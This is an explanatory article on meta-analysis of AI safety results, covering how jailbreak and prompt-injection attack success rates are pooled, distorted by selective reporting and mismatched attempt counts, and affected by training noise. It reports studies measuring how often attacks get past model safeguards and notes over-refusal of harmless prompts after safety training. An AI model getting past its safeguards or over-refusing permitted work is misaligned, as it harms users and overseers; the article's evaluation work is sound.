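# Correcting for selective reporting in the evidence on AI safety techniques

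## How results are pooled, and how selective reporting distorts the pool

Meta-analysis statistically combines results from two or more studies of the same question. Medical researchers use it when several trials of one treatment disagree, or when each trial is too small to be conclusive. It could be similarly useful in AI safety, where many papers report that some attack gets past a model's safeguards, or that some training method strengthens them, and readers want to know how large the effect is across all of those papers.

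Averaging the published results overstates a technique's usual effect if researchers tend to publish their better results. Statisticians correct for this with two kinds of model. Selection models estimate what went unreported, and bias models adjust each study for its own errors. Both extend ordinary pooling, so this section starts there.

### What the studies measure

Developers train language models to refuse hazardous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the refusal, and a jailbreak study measures how often that works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to elicit prohibited content that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 264 hazardous prompts, first as written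 and then reworked with known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The first test is needed as a baseline because some models answer some hazardous requests without an attack.

In a safety-training study, the prompts stay the same and the model changes. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, gave two small Llama models extra training on prompts that had sometimes succeeded against them. On the smaller model, training on the hardest of those prompts cut the attack success rate from 20.1% to 1.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks from 14.3% to 90.0%. The paper reports both results, and reporting only the attack success rates would have been accurate but badly misleading.

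*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One common experiment switches off a component and measures how much worse the model does at a task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does this with 144 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text. It selects the five heads with the largest effects on one part of the data, then measures them again on another part. Switching off these five still does more damage than switching off random heads or other heads from the same layers. An interpretability paper that reports an effect like this can enter a pool if it also reports some measure of the effect's uncertainty.

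### The effect in one study

Every study has an estimand, the exact quantity its authors set out to estimate, not the number they obtained. To combine studies, a reviewer first converts each result into an effect size, a number on a common scale that measures how much the technique changed the outcome.

In an invented safety-training study, a model gives harmful responses to 60 of 100 prompts before training and 20 of 100 afterwards. The odds of a harmful response are the harmful count divided by the harmless count, so they fall from 60/40 = 1.5 to 20/80 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167. Its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is about −1.79. Zero would mean no change, and a negative value means fewer harmful responses.

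The logarithm makes the scale symmetric. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that a halving and a doubling of the odds should average to no effect, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero.

One reason not to use the simple difference, 40 percentage points, is that a model starting at 20% cannot fall that far, however good the training. On the log odds scale, the drop from 20.1% to 1.1% that Gupta and colleagues measured is about −3.1, a larger effect than the −1.79 in the invented study, though it covers only 19 points. However, people misread this scale. In the invented study, the odds of a harmful response fell to a sixth of what they were, while the rate fell only to a third.

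The effect size needs a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its estimand that chance alone produces. For a log odds ratio from two independent samples, the formula uses the four counts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{80}} \approx 0.32$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −2.42 to −1.16. This corresponds to odds ratios of roughly 0.09 to 0.31.

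How precise a study looks depends on whether its answers are treated as independent. If the researchers put the same 100 prompts to the model before and after training, the two sets of answers are correlated, and a formula that ignores the correlation will probably make the study look less precise than it is. Counting ten attempts at one prompt as ten separate prompts makes the study look more precise than it is. This is the more dangerous mistake, because it gives the study too much weight in the pool.

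### Pooling three studies by hand

Most meta-analysis is some version of a weighted average, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers. The most common method, inverse-variance weighting, weights each study by one divided by the variance of its estimate (the square of the standard error). More precise studies therefore count for more, and if all the studies share one true effect, the pooled estimate is as precise as a weighted average can be.

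Here are three invented studies of the same kind of safety training. Study A is the one above, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Study | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | −1.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 5 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 5 |

The weights sum to 20, so the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{10(-1.8)+5(-1.4)+5(-0.4)}{20} = \frac{-27}{20} = -1.35$$

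and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{20}$, about 0.22.

That standard error assumes that A, B and C all estimate the same underlying effect and differ only by chance. The assumption looks doubtful here, since A and C are 1.4 apart, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference between them. It also looks doubtful in real data. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, attacks raised the unsafe-response rate of the three smaller models by about 21 points on average, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. No single number describes the attacks' effect on all these models, even if some of the difference comes from the judging or from models that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

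The random-effects model drops the assumption of one shared effect. It writes the estimate from study $i$ as

$$y_i = \theta + u_i + e_i$$

where $\theta$ is the average effect across studies, $u_i$ is the amount by which the true effect in study $i$ departs from that average, and $e_i$ is the chance error, whose size the standard error describes. Heterogeneity is real variation in the effect from one study to another, beyond chance, and the model measures it as the variance of $u_i$, written $\tau^2$. The usual assumption is that the $u_i$ follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check.

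There are several ways to estimate $\tau^2$. The DerSimonian–Laird method is not the best of them, but it needs only a pencil. First add up the squared distances from the pooled estimate, each multiplied by its weight:

$$Q = 10(0.45)^2 + 5(0.05)^2 + 5(0.95)^2 = 6.55$$

If chance were the only source of disagreement among the three studies, $Q$ would average 2, one less than the number of studies. The actual $Q$ is 4.55 higher. To convert this excess into $\tau^2$, we divide it by a scaling constant, which is the sum of the weights minus the ratio of the sum of squared weights to the sum of the weights (20 − 150/20 = 12.5). This gives $\tau^2$ = 4.55/12.5 = 0.364.

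Each study's variance then grows by 0.364, so the weights become 1/0.464 = 2.16 for A and 1/0.564 = 1.77 for each of B and C. The new pooled estimate is −1.24 with a standard error of 0.42. Its 95% interval runs from −2.06 to −0.42, nearly twice as wide as before.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, $\theta$, though people often read it as the range of effects to expect. The spread of true effects depends on $\tau$, the square root of 0.364, which is about 0.6. If we take the estimates at face value, 95% of true effects would lie between −2.42 and −0.06, so in some settings the training would do almost nothing. That range is rough, because three studies are far too few to estimate $\tau$ well.

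The new weights are also more even. Study A's share of the total drops from 50% to 38%, and C's rises from 25% to 31%. Deeks and colleagues warn that if small studies exaggerate the effect, a random-effects analysis makes the exaggeration worse by giving those studies more weight.

### Losing the weakest study

Suppose now that the team behind study C looks at its −0.4, finds it dull, and moves on to another project.

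This is selective reporting, which means letting a result influence whether or how it is reported. When it happens to a whole study, as here, it is called publication bias. It can also happen inside a published paper, when researchers measure several outcomes and leave out the disappointing ones. Medicine has good records of both, because trials often leave a protocol that outsiders can compare with the article. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison of 227 protocols with 333 matching articles, in which 7% of the planned primary outcomes and 19% of the secondary ones never appeared. A later check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals found no results for 42% of the planned outcomes. Published trials also tend to show larger effects than unpublished ones.

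Without C, the reviewer has only A and B, and their weighted average is −25/15 = −1.67. $Q$ is 0.53, below the average of 1 that chance alone would produce with two studies, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero.

| | All three studies | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled log odds ratio | −1.24 | −1.67 |
| Odds ratio | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Heterogeneity ($\tau^2$) | 0.364 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.42 | 0.26 |
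| 95% interval | −2.06 to −0.42 | −2.17 to −1.16 |

Without C, the estimate is about a third further from zero, and the interval has narrowed from 1.64 wide to 1.01 even though the reviewer has less data. C was the source of nearly all the disagreement, so without it the model estimates no heterogeneity and does not widen the interval to allow for any. (Under the simpler assumption of one shared effect, losing C widens the interval a little.) The reviewer cannot tell from A and B that C is missing, and is likely to welcome their close agreement.

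The intervals in the table assume $\tau^2$ is known exactly, which makes them too narrow when studies are few. A common adjustment, named after Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman, allows for that uncertainty. Applied to all three studies, it gives −3.03 to 0.55, which includes zero, meaning no effect. Cochrane's software prompts users to apply the adjustment only when there are more than two studies and $\tau^2$ is above zero. A reviewer who followed the prompts would therefore report −3.03 to 0.55 with C in the pool, and −2.17 to −1.16 with C missing. Deeks and colleagues think the adjusted interval is probably too wide with only three studies, so the contrast overstates the distortion from omitting C, but the direction of the distortion is the same.

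The same handbook chapter generally advises against excluding a study because of its result. In this example the reviewer excluded nothing, but exclusion based on results had already happened before the search for studies began.

### Missing results and wrong results

Adding C back would not necessarily correct the average, because the studies that did appear may also be inaccurate. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, is a tool for judging how much missing evidence distorts a meta-analysis. It covers results that are absent from the pool, but leaves to other tools any result that is present because researchers picked it from several measurements or analyses based on how it came out.

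Safety researchers have plenty of room to choose which results to report. Most jailbreaks can be run in many configurations, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a headline success rate may reflect the chosen configuration more than the attack's general behaviour. Maple and colleagues disclose that they chose the configurations with the highest success rates on three trial models. They also failed to reproduce some published rates. That alone doesn't show that the original papers reported selectively, since the benchmark used newer models and the papers define success differently.

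Suppose that A, B and C each reported the best of several training runs, and that this exaggerated every log odds ratio by 0.3. Without the exaggeration, the pooled estimate would be −0.94 instead of −1.24. The heterogeneity and the width of the interval would be the same, because an error that all the studies share does not change the differences between them. Adding more studies with the same bias would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The random-effects average is correct only if the errors in different studies balance out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely.

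An error of 0.3 in log odds is also modest compared with the difference that the choice of judge can make. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one family of attacks with two judges. The mean attack success rate was 96.0% with a keyword rule and 2.7% with a language model following a stricter rubric, a difference of almost 7 in log odds.

A correction has to account for which results are missing and how far off the reported results are. Selection models address the first problem, and bias models address the second. In the invented example, a reviewer who sees only A and B, both exaggerated, gets an estimate of −1.67. Recovering C brings the estimate to −1.24, and removing the exaggeration from A and B without recovering C brings it to −1.37. Both corrections are needed to reach −0.94.

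## When two attack success rates measure the same thing

Studies A, B and C are invented, so they can all measure the same quantity, but published attack success rates often measure different ones. In some studies, an attack counts as successful if it works on the first attempt, and in others if it works at least once in several hundred attempts. The average of two such rates measures neither quantity, and recovering missing studies or removing exaggeration won't fix that. A reviewer has to work out what each study was estimating before pooling the results.

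### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of test prompts on which an attack succeeds as an estimate of a wider probability, the estimand. Similarly, if 65% of the patients in a medical trial survive for three years, doctors care mostly because of what that implies for patients outside the trial.

To define its estimand, a study has to specify a threat model, which here consists of success criteria, which define the responses that count as harmful; a distribution of requests, which describes what attackers ask for and how often; and the conditions of attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can tune the attack on the same prompts later used to score it. The study only approximates some of these, using a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of test prompts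 in place of the distribution.

Changing the number of attempts changes the estimand. Draw a request at random from the distribution, and let $s_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ on that request meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr(s_1 = 1) \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr(s_k = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le K)$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the single-attempt rate and $\alpha_K$ is the best-of-$K$ rate. Researchers call both of them the attack success rate.

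Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands themselves be worth comparing. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate wouldn't show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate measure its own estimand accurately. This fails if the judge makes mistakes (a problem for bias models) or if the test prompts don't represent the intended requests. In a 2024 evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category.

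### A comparison across two estimands

One of the comparisons they criticise comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested their own attack, Generation Exploitation, against an established one called GCG. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the attack success rates were 89% and 31%. For GCG, Huang and colleagues judged one response per prompt. For their own attack they generated 392 responses per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and judged that one. If a prompt has even a 1% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. So the 89% is close to a best-of-392 rate, the 31% is a single-attempt rate, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better. (Generation Exploitation may still be the better one.)

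Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate was much higher under some than others. Under the settings with higher best-of-49 rates, some prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, while others worked less often. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but 49 attempts were enough to turn many of the small chances into successes.

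Much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repeated attempts. Chu and colleagues tested 160 prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and reported a 31% success rate with no jailbreak and one response per prompt. The best of the 17 jailbreaks they tested reached 88%, with about 50 attempts per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified prompts 50 times each, they got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak's log odds ratio is about 2.8 against the 31% baseline and about 0.4 against the 83% baseline. The second figure is rough because the two teams used different judges and sampling settings, but only that comparison uses similar numbers of attempts on both sides.

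Nguyen and colleagues saw the same thing on 50 other requests. With one response per request and no jailbreak, their stricter judge found no successes against Llama 2. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, attempts are independent, and all prompts are equally hard. Ten attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, so the best-of-10 rate is about 40%. For 50 attempts it is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. In general,

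$$\alpha_K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than this, and one whose attempts are near-copies of each other will do worse.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, which lowers the best-of-$K$ rate for a given single-attempt rate. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. The single-attempt rate is still 5%, but the best-of-$K$ rate cannot exceed 50%. Once an attacker has succeeded on the easy prompts, further attempts on them add nothing, and the remaining prompts are harder than average.

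A less extreme version lets the chance of success vary smoothly from prompt to prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the average and the spread (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the rates above). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 19$, the average chance of success is 5%, and the share of prompts still unbroken after $K$ attempts simplifies to $19/(19+K)$.

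| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 5% | Beta distribution averaging 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 50% |

If all prompts are equally hard, about 14 extra attempts halve the share still unbroken, whereas with the Beta distribution, halving it eventually requires doubling the total number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in data from 159 harmful prompts. On any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. For most of the models, though, the average of that chance across prompts falls much more slowly, because a few prompts are very hard to break.

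The gap can be large for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against a pool of strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from the 4.7% rate, the equal-difficulty formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some of the shortfall may come from attempts that weren't independent.

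Varying difficulty also means that an attack that does better than another with one attempt can do worse with fifteen. Feng and colleagues found such a pair of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, the attack that started behind had succeeded on 93% of prompts and the other on 75%.

A reviewer can sometimes convert one kind of attack success rate into another. From 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted best-of-1,000 rates with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when the simple formula was applied to each prompt's observed success rate. The conversion requires the number of successes on each prompt, which can't be recovered from an overall rate. It also requires a distribution that matches how success rates vary across prompts. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), many prompts never worked in 100 attempts while others worked nearly every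 time, and a single Beta distribution could not fit both groups. Assuming that some share of the prompts can never succeed solved this problem, but a reviewer can't tell from 100 failures whether a prompt never works or works once in 10,000 attempts.

### Choosing the estimand after seeing the results

Two studies may honestly report attack success rates with different estimands. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports an experiment with 36 configurations of one attack on the model Mistral-7B. The average configuration succeeded on 16% of prompts, the best one succeeded on 81%, and for every prompt, at least one configuration succeeded. The 16% is the expected success rate for an attacker who picks a configuration at random, the 81% is the rate for one who already knows which is best, and the 100% is the rate for one who can try them all. Each rate is reasonable to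 want to know, and the paper reports all three, along with the rate for each configuration.

Researchers are reporting selectively when they compute several of these and choose which one to publish based on the results. Suppose two teams test the same defence, and each measures its effect with one attempt and with 50. They get the following log odds ratios, where more negative means a stronger defence.

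| | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Team 2 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Average | −1.05 | −0.95 |

If each team publishes only its stronger result, the reviewer sees −1.5 and −1.4. Their average, −1.45, is well beyond the average for either estimand. Both published numbers are accurate, and both papers may describe their methods fully. The reviewer will probably attribute the different attempt counts to different research interests.

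The choice of measure can determine which of two conditions looks safer. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic reports a test of prompt injections on models operating a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting and 6.21% when it didn't, so the extra reasoning seems to make the model slightly more vulnerable. But at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios with the extra reasoning and in 9 without it, so by that measure the reasoning seems to help, though a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. Anthropic published both measures, so readers can see that they disagree. If it had published only one, readers would need to know that it had chosen that measure before running the test.

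### Which scale to pool on

Once the estimands match, the reviewer has to choose an effect size. A difference in percentage points is easy to understand, but the starting rate limits how large it can be. Without any attack, the models in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% of prompts about sexual content, so a perfect defence would lower the rate by 1.56 points in the first category and 20.31 in the second.

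The log odds ratio is usually the better scale for pooling, because a technique's effect on that scale depends less on the baseline. The reviewer can then convert the pooled result back to a rate of harmful responses for any baseline. For example, the pooled estimate of −1.24 from studies A, B and C corresponds to a drop from 60% harmful responses to about 30%, or from 5% to about 1.5%.

However, the log odds ratio does not correct for different numbers of attempts. Take two attacks that succeed on 5% and 10% of attempts, with all prompts equally hard. At one attempt, the log odds ratio between them is 0.75. At 50 attempts, the rates are 92.3% and 99.5%, and the log odds ratio is 2.78, though neither attack has changed. (On a less familiar scale, $\ln(-\ln(1-\text{rate}))$, the gap would be 0.72 at any number of attempts. That only works if prompts are equally hard, so it isn't much of a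 rescue.)

Rates near 0% and 100% cause problems on every scale. If safety training cuts harmful responses from 20 in 100 to none, the log odds ratio involves the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The traditional fix is to add a half to each of the four counts, which gives a log odds ratio of −3.9 with a standard error of 1.44. Adding a tenth instead gives −5.5. This arbitrary choice moves the estimate by more than the whole effect in study B. Because the standard error is so large, this study would get about a twentieth of study A's weight under the simple inverse-variance method, even though its training worked better.

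With percentage points, the error is in the opposite direction. The usual formula treats an observed rate of 0% as having no chance error, which makes the study look more precise than it is. One experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* had no successes. Resampling the data to estimate uncertainty gave an interval from 0% to 0%, but an exact calculation put the upper limit at 3.6%.

A reviewer with the raw counts can avoid both problems by fitting a logistic model with random effects, which uses the counts without adding anything to them. But no model can recover a difference that the study design has hidden. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests 100 times each and scored the responses with a keyword rule, the attack success rate was already 100%, so no jailbreak could have raised it.

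### Are any two studies comparable?

A sceptic might conclude that pooling is hopeless. Jailbreak studies differ in their models, prompts, judges and attempt limits, and these differences can overturn a result. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one attack led another by 64% to 32% when it could use up to 25 responses per request and its rival got one. When both could use at most five, it trailed by 16% to 66%. (The new rules also restricted how the first attack searched, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

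But two measurements can be comparable even if their procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in English and French takes different procedures, although the definition of toxic speech can be the same. Using the same benchmark on two versions of a model, on the other hand, gives a misleading comparison if the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark's questions. The sceptic's standard would also rule out much more than meta-analysis. If no result carried over from one setting to another, we couldn't use even a single study to learn about next month's model.

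Two attack success rates can sometimes support a conclusion even when they measure different things. On another prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Extra attempts can only raise a success rate, so Claude Opus 5 would still have the lower rate on that benchmark if both models faced the same number of attempts.

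For a whole pool of studies, the usual approach is meta-regression, which adds measured differences between studies to the random-effects model as covariates:

$$y_i = \theta + \beta x_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is some feature of study $i$, such as the number of attempts, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the Beta parameter) is the change in the average effect per unit of $x_i$. Suppose five studies of a defence allow one attempt per prompt and find an average log odds ratio of −1.8, and five equally precise studies allow 50 attempts and find −0.6. A simple pool gives −1.2, which describes neither situation, and the gap adds about 0.4 to the estimated heterogeneity, $\tau^2$. Setting $x_i$ to 0 for one attempt and 1 for 50 gives $\theta = -1.8$ and $\beta = 1.2$. The model now gives a separate estimate for each situation, and $\tau^2$ covers only the variation that the number of attempts doesn't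 explain.

This answers the sceptic well, but it has limits. Statisticians advise having at least about ten studies for meta-regression, and jailbreak studies could easily differ in more ways than there are studies. Researchers also don't assign attempt limits at random. If the teams that allow 50 attempts also tend to test weaker models, $\beta$ will mix the two effects. A covariate also wouldn't help with the two teams that each published their stronger result, since the reviewer would see one flattering number at each attempt count.

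The covariates also have to be public. VentureBeat compared what developers disclosed about prompt injection in 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many academic papers also define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. They ran their own experiments because the data others had logged were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

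## How uncertain a single safety result is

Once a reviewer has matched the estimands, both kinds of correction rely on each study's standard error. If that standard error is too small, a difference that chance could easily produce looks like a real effect.

Many papers don't report a standard error at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. When safety papers do report a standard error, it often covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Study A's standard error of 0.32, for example, accounts for how the counts would change with another 100 prompts, but not for the slightly different model that repeating the same training would have produced.

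### Five sources of chance

Suppose a team trains a model to refuse hazardous requests and then measures how often it still complies. Chance can affect the result through:

- the test prompts, since another list of requests would give another rate;
- the sampled responses, since a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time;
- the post-training seed, which fixes the random choices (such as the order of the examples) in the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and includes the safety training;
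- the pretraining run, which produced that raw text predictor, or base model, and made random choices of its own;
- the model family, since the team probably tested one or two families and readers care about others.

The last three are nested: each family contains several possible pretraining runs, and each run several possible post-training seeds. If a study covers $F$ families, $R$ runs in each, $P$ post-training seeds on each run, $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each prompt, the variance of its average rate is roughly

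$$SE^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{family}}^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{FR}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{FRP}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{FRPNK}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that one source contributes, and its denominator is the number of independent draws the study made from that source. The prompt term is divided only by $N$ because every model answers the same prompts. (This is slightly pessimistic, since some prompts are hard for one model and easy for another, and that part does shrink as the study adds models.)

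Most studies test one model, so $F$, $R$ and $P$ are all 1. The first three terms then count in full, and the study has no data to estimate them. A standard error based only on variation across prompts and responses omits these terms, and adding prompts does not reduce them.

### Prompts and responses

Testing on a limited number of prompts can by itself make a result quite uncertain. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. Its success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Common sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 entries, and some papers use as few as 40 of those prompts.

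Beyer and colleagues also checked a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the counts from a chart. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, o1 answered 92.8% and Claude 88.8%, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (p = 0.12). On 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's (p = 0.004). With human judges, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test might have detected smaller differences. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's conclusion because it also rests on larger internal datasets. They concede that 50 prompts can be enough when an effect is very large.

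Sampling adds noise to the result for each prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label. The average rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

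Temperature 0 is supposed to remove the randomness, but small differences in how graphics processors add numbers can still change the text. One model gave five identical responses to only 154 requests (17.6%). For 9 of those 154, the judge gave different labels to identical text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 1 matched the majority label of five responses 90.3% of the time. The mismatches are a real problem for judging whether a particular request works, but they matter less for the overall rate because label changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If a study draws one response per prompt, each success or failure reflects both the prompt's difficulty and the randomness of that response. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion therefore already includes the noise from sampling responses, and adding a separate term would count it twice.

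### Training the same model again

Changing the training seed can change the overall rate at which a model fulfills unsafe requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave two small open models extra training on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. They repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

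An interval around the 73% based only on the number of prompts would run from about 69% to 77%, so it would exclude the result of an equally valid run. On the log odds scale, the two results are 0.52 apart, more than the exaggeration of 0.3 in the earlier example with studies A, B and C. Some of this gap probably comes from sampling responses. It is also the widest gap Fraser and colleagues found, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. The direction of the effect was stable, with the extra training making both models fulfil more unsafe requests for both sets of training data.

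Temperature is different because researchers choose it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over more prompts and repetitions reduces the noise they cause, but not the error from a setting that stays the same throughout. When Fraser and colleagues averaged over five seeds, the retrained Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but a team with only one seed could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. Larsen found that full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses became less coherent.

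Small details of the software can have a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues ran the attack GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable variants of the code and got success rates from 71% to 85%. They used 100 prompts, so some of that spread could be chance. But readers can't see the spread when a paper uses only one variant, and running that variant on more prompts wouldn't show how the results differ between variants.

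### Models that differ only by chance

Fraser and colleagues started from finished models, so they couldn't vary the pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied it by using an existing collection of one-billion-parameter base models made from 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of training text and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different seeds. The researchers gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

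Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's profile was the share of its responses to each prompt that weren't refusals. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
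|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which jailbreaks work, but a new pretraining run changes it noticeably. Using different data as well makes little further difference. The sizes of these three effects had the same order in all 25 recipes.

The seed itself doesn't seem to be what matters. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, tiny numerical differences on the hardware built up, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with models from the original run and with each other. They also checked whether WildGuard was mislabeling near-identical responses in the same way, which would inflate the highest correlation. With human labels for four of the models, pairs from the same run still had a higher correlation than pairs from different runs,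 by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' overall failure rates to the data recipe (interval 12–70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%). The intervals are very wide, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. With a different judge model, the pretraining run had the largest share.

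Comparisons between attacks are the most uncertain. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run. A paper's ranking of attacks on one model may therefore reflect chance differences in that model's pretraining.

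These figures may not apply directly to current commercial models. The largest models had one billion parameters, although versions with 150 million and 300 million showed the same pattern. All the models share one architecture and one post-training method. WildGuard also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which Chang and colleagues lowered to 27.8% after an audit against human labels.

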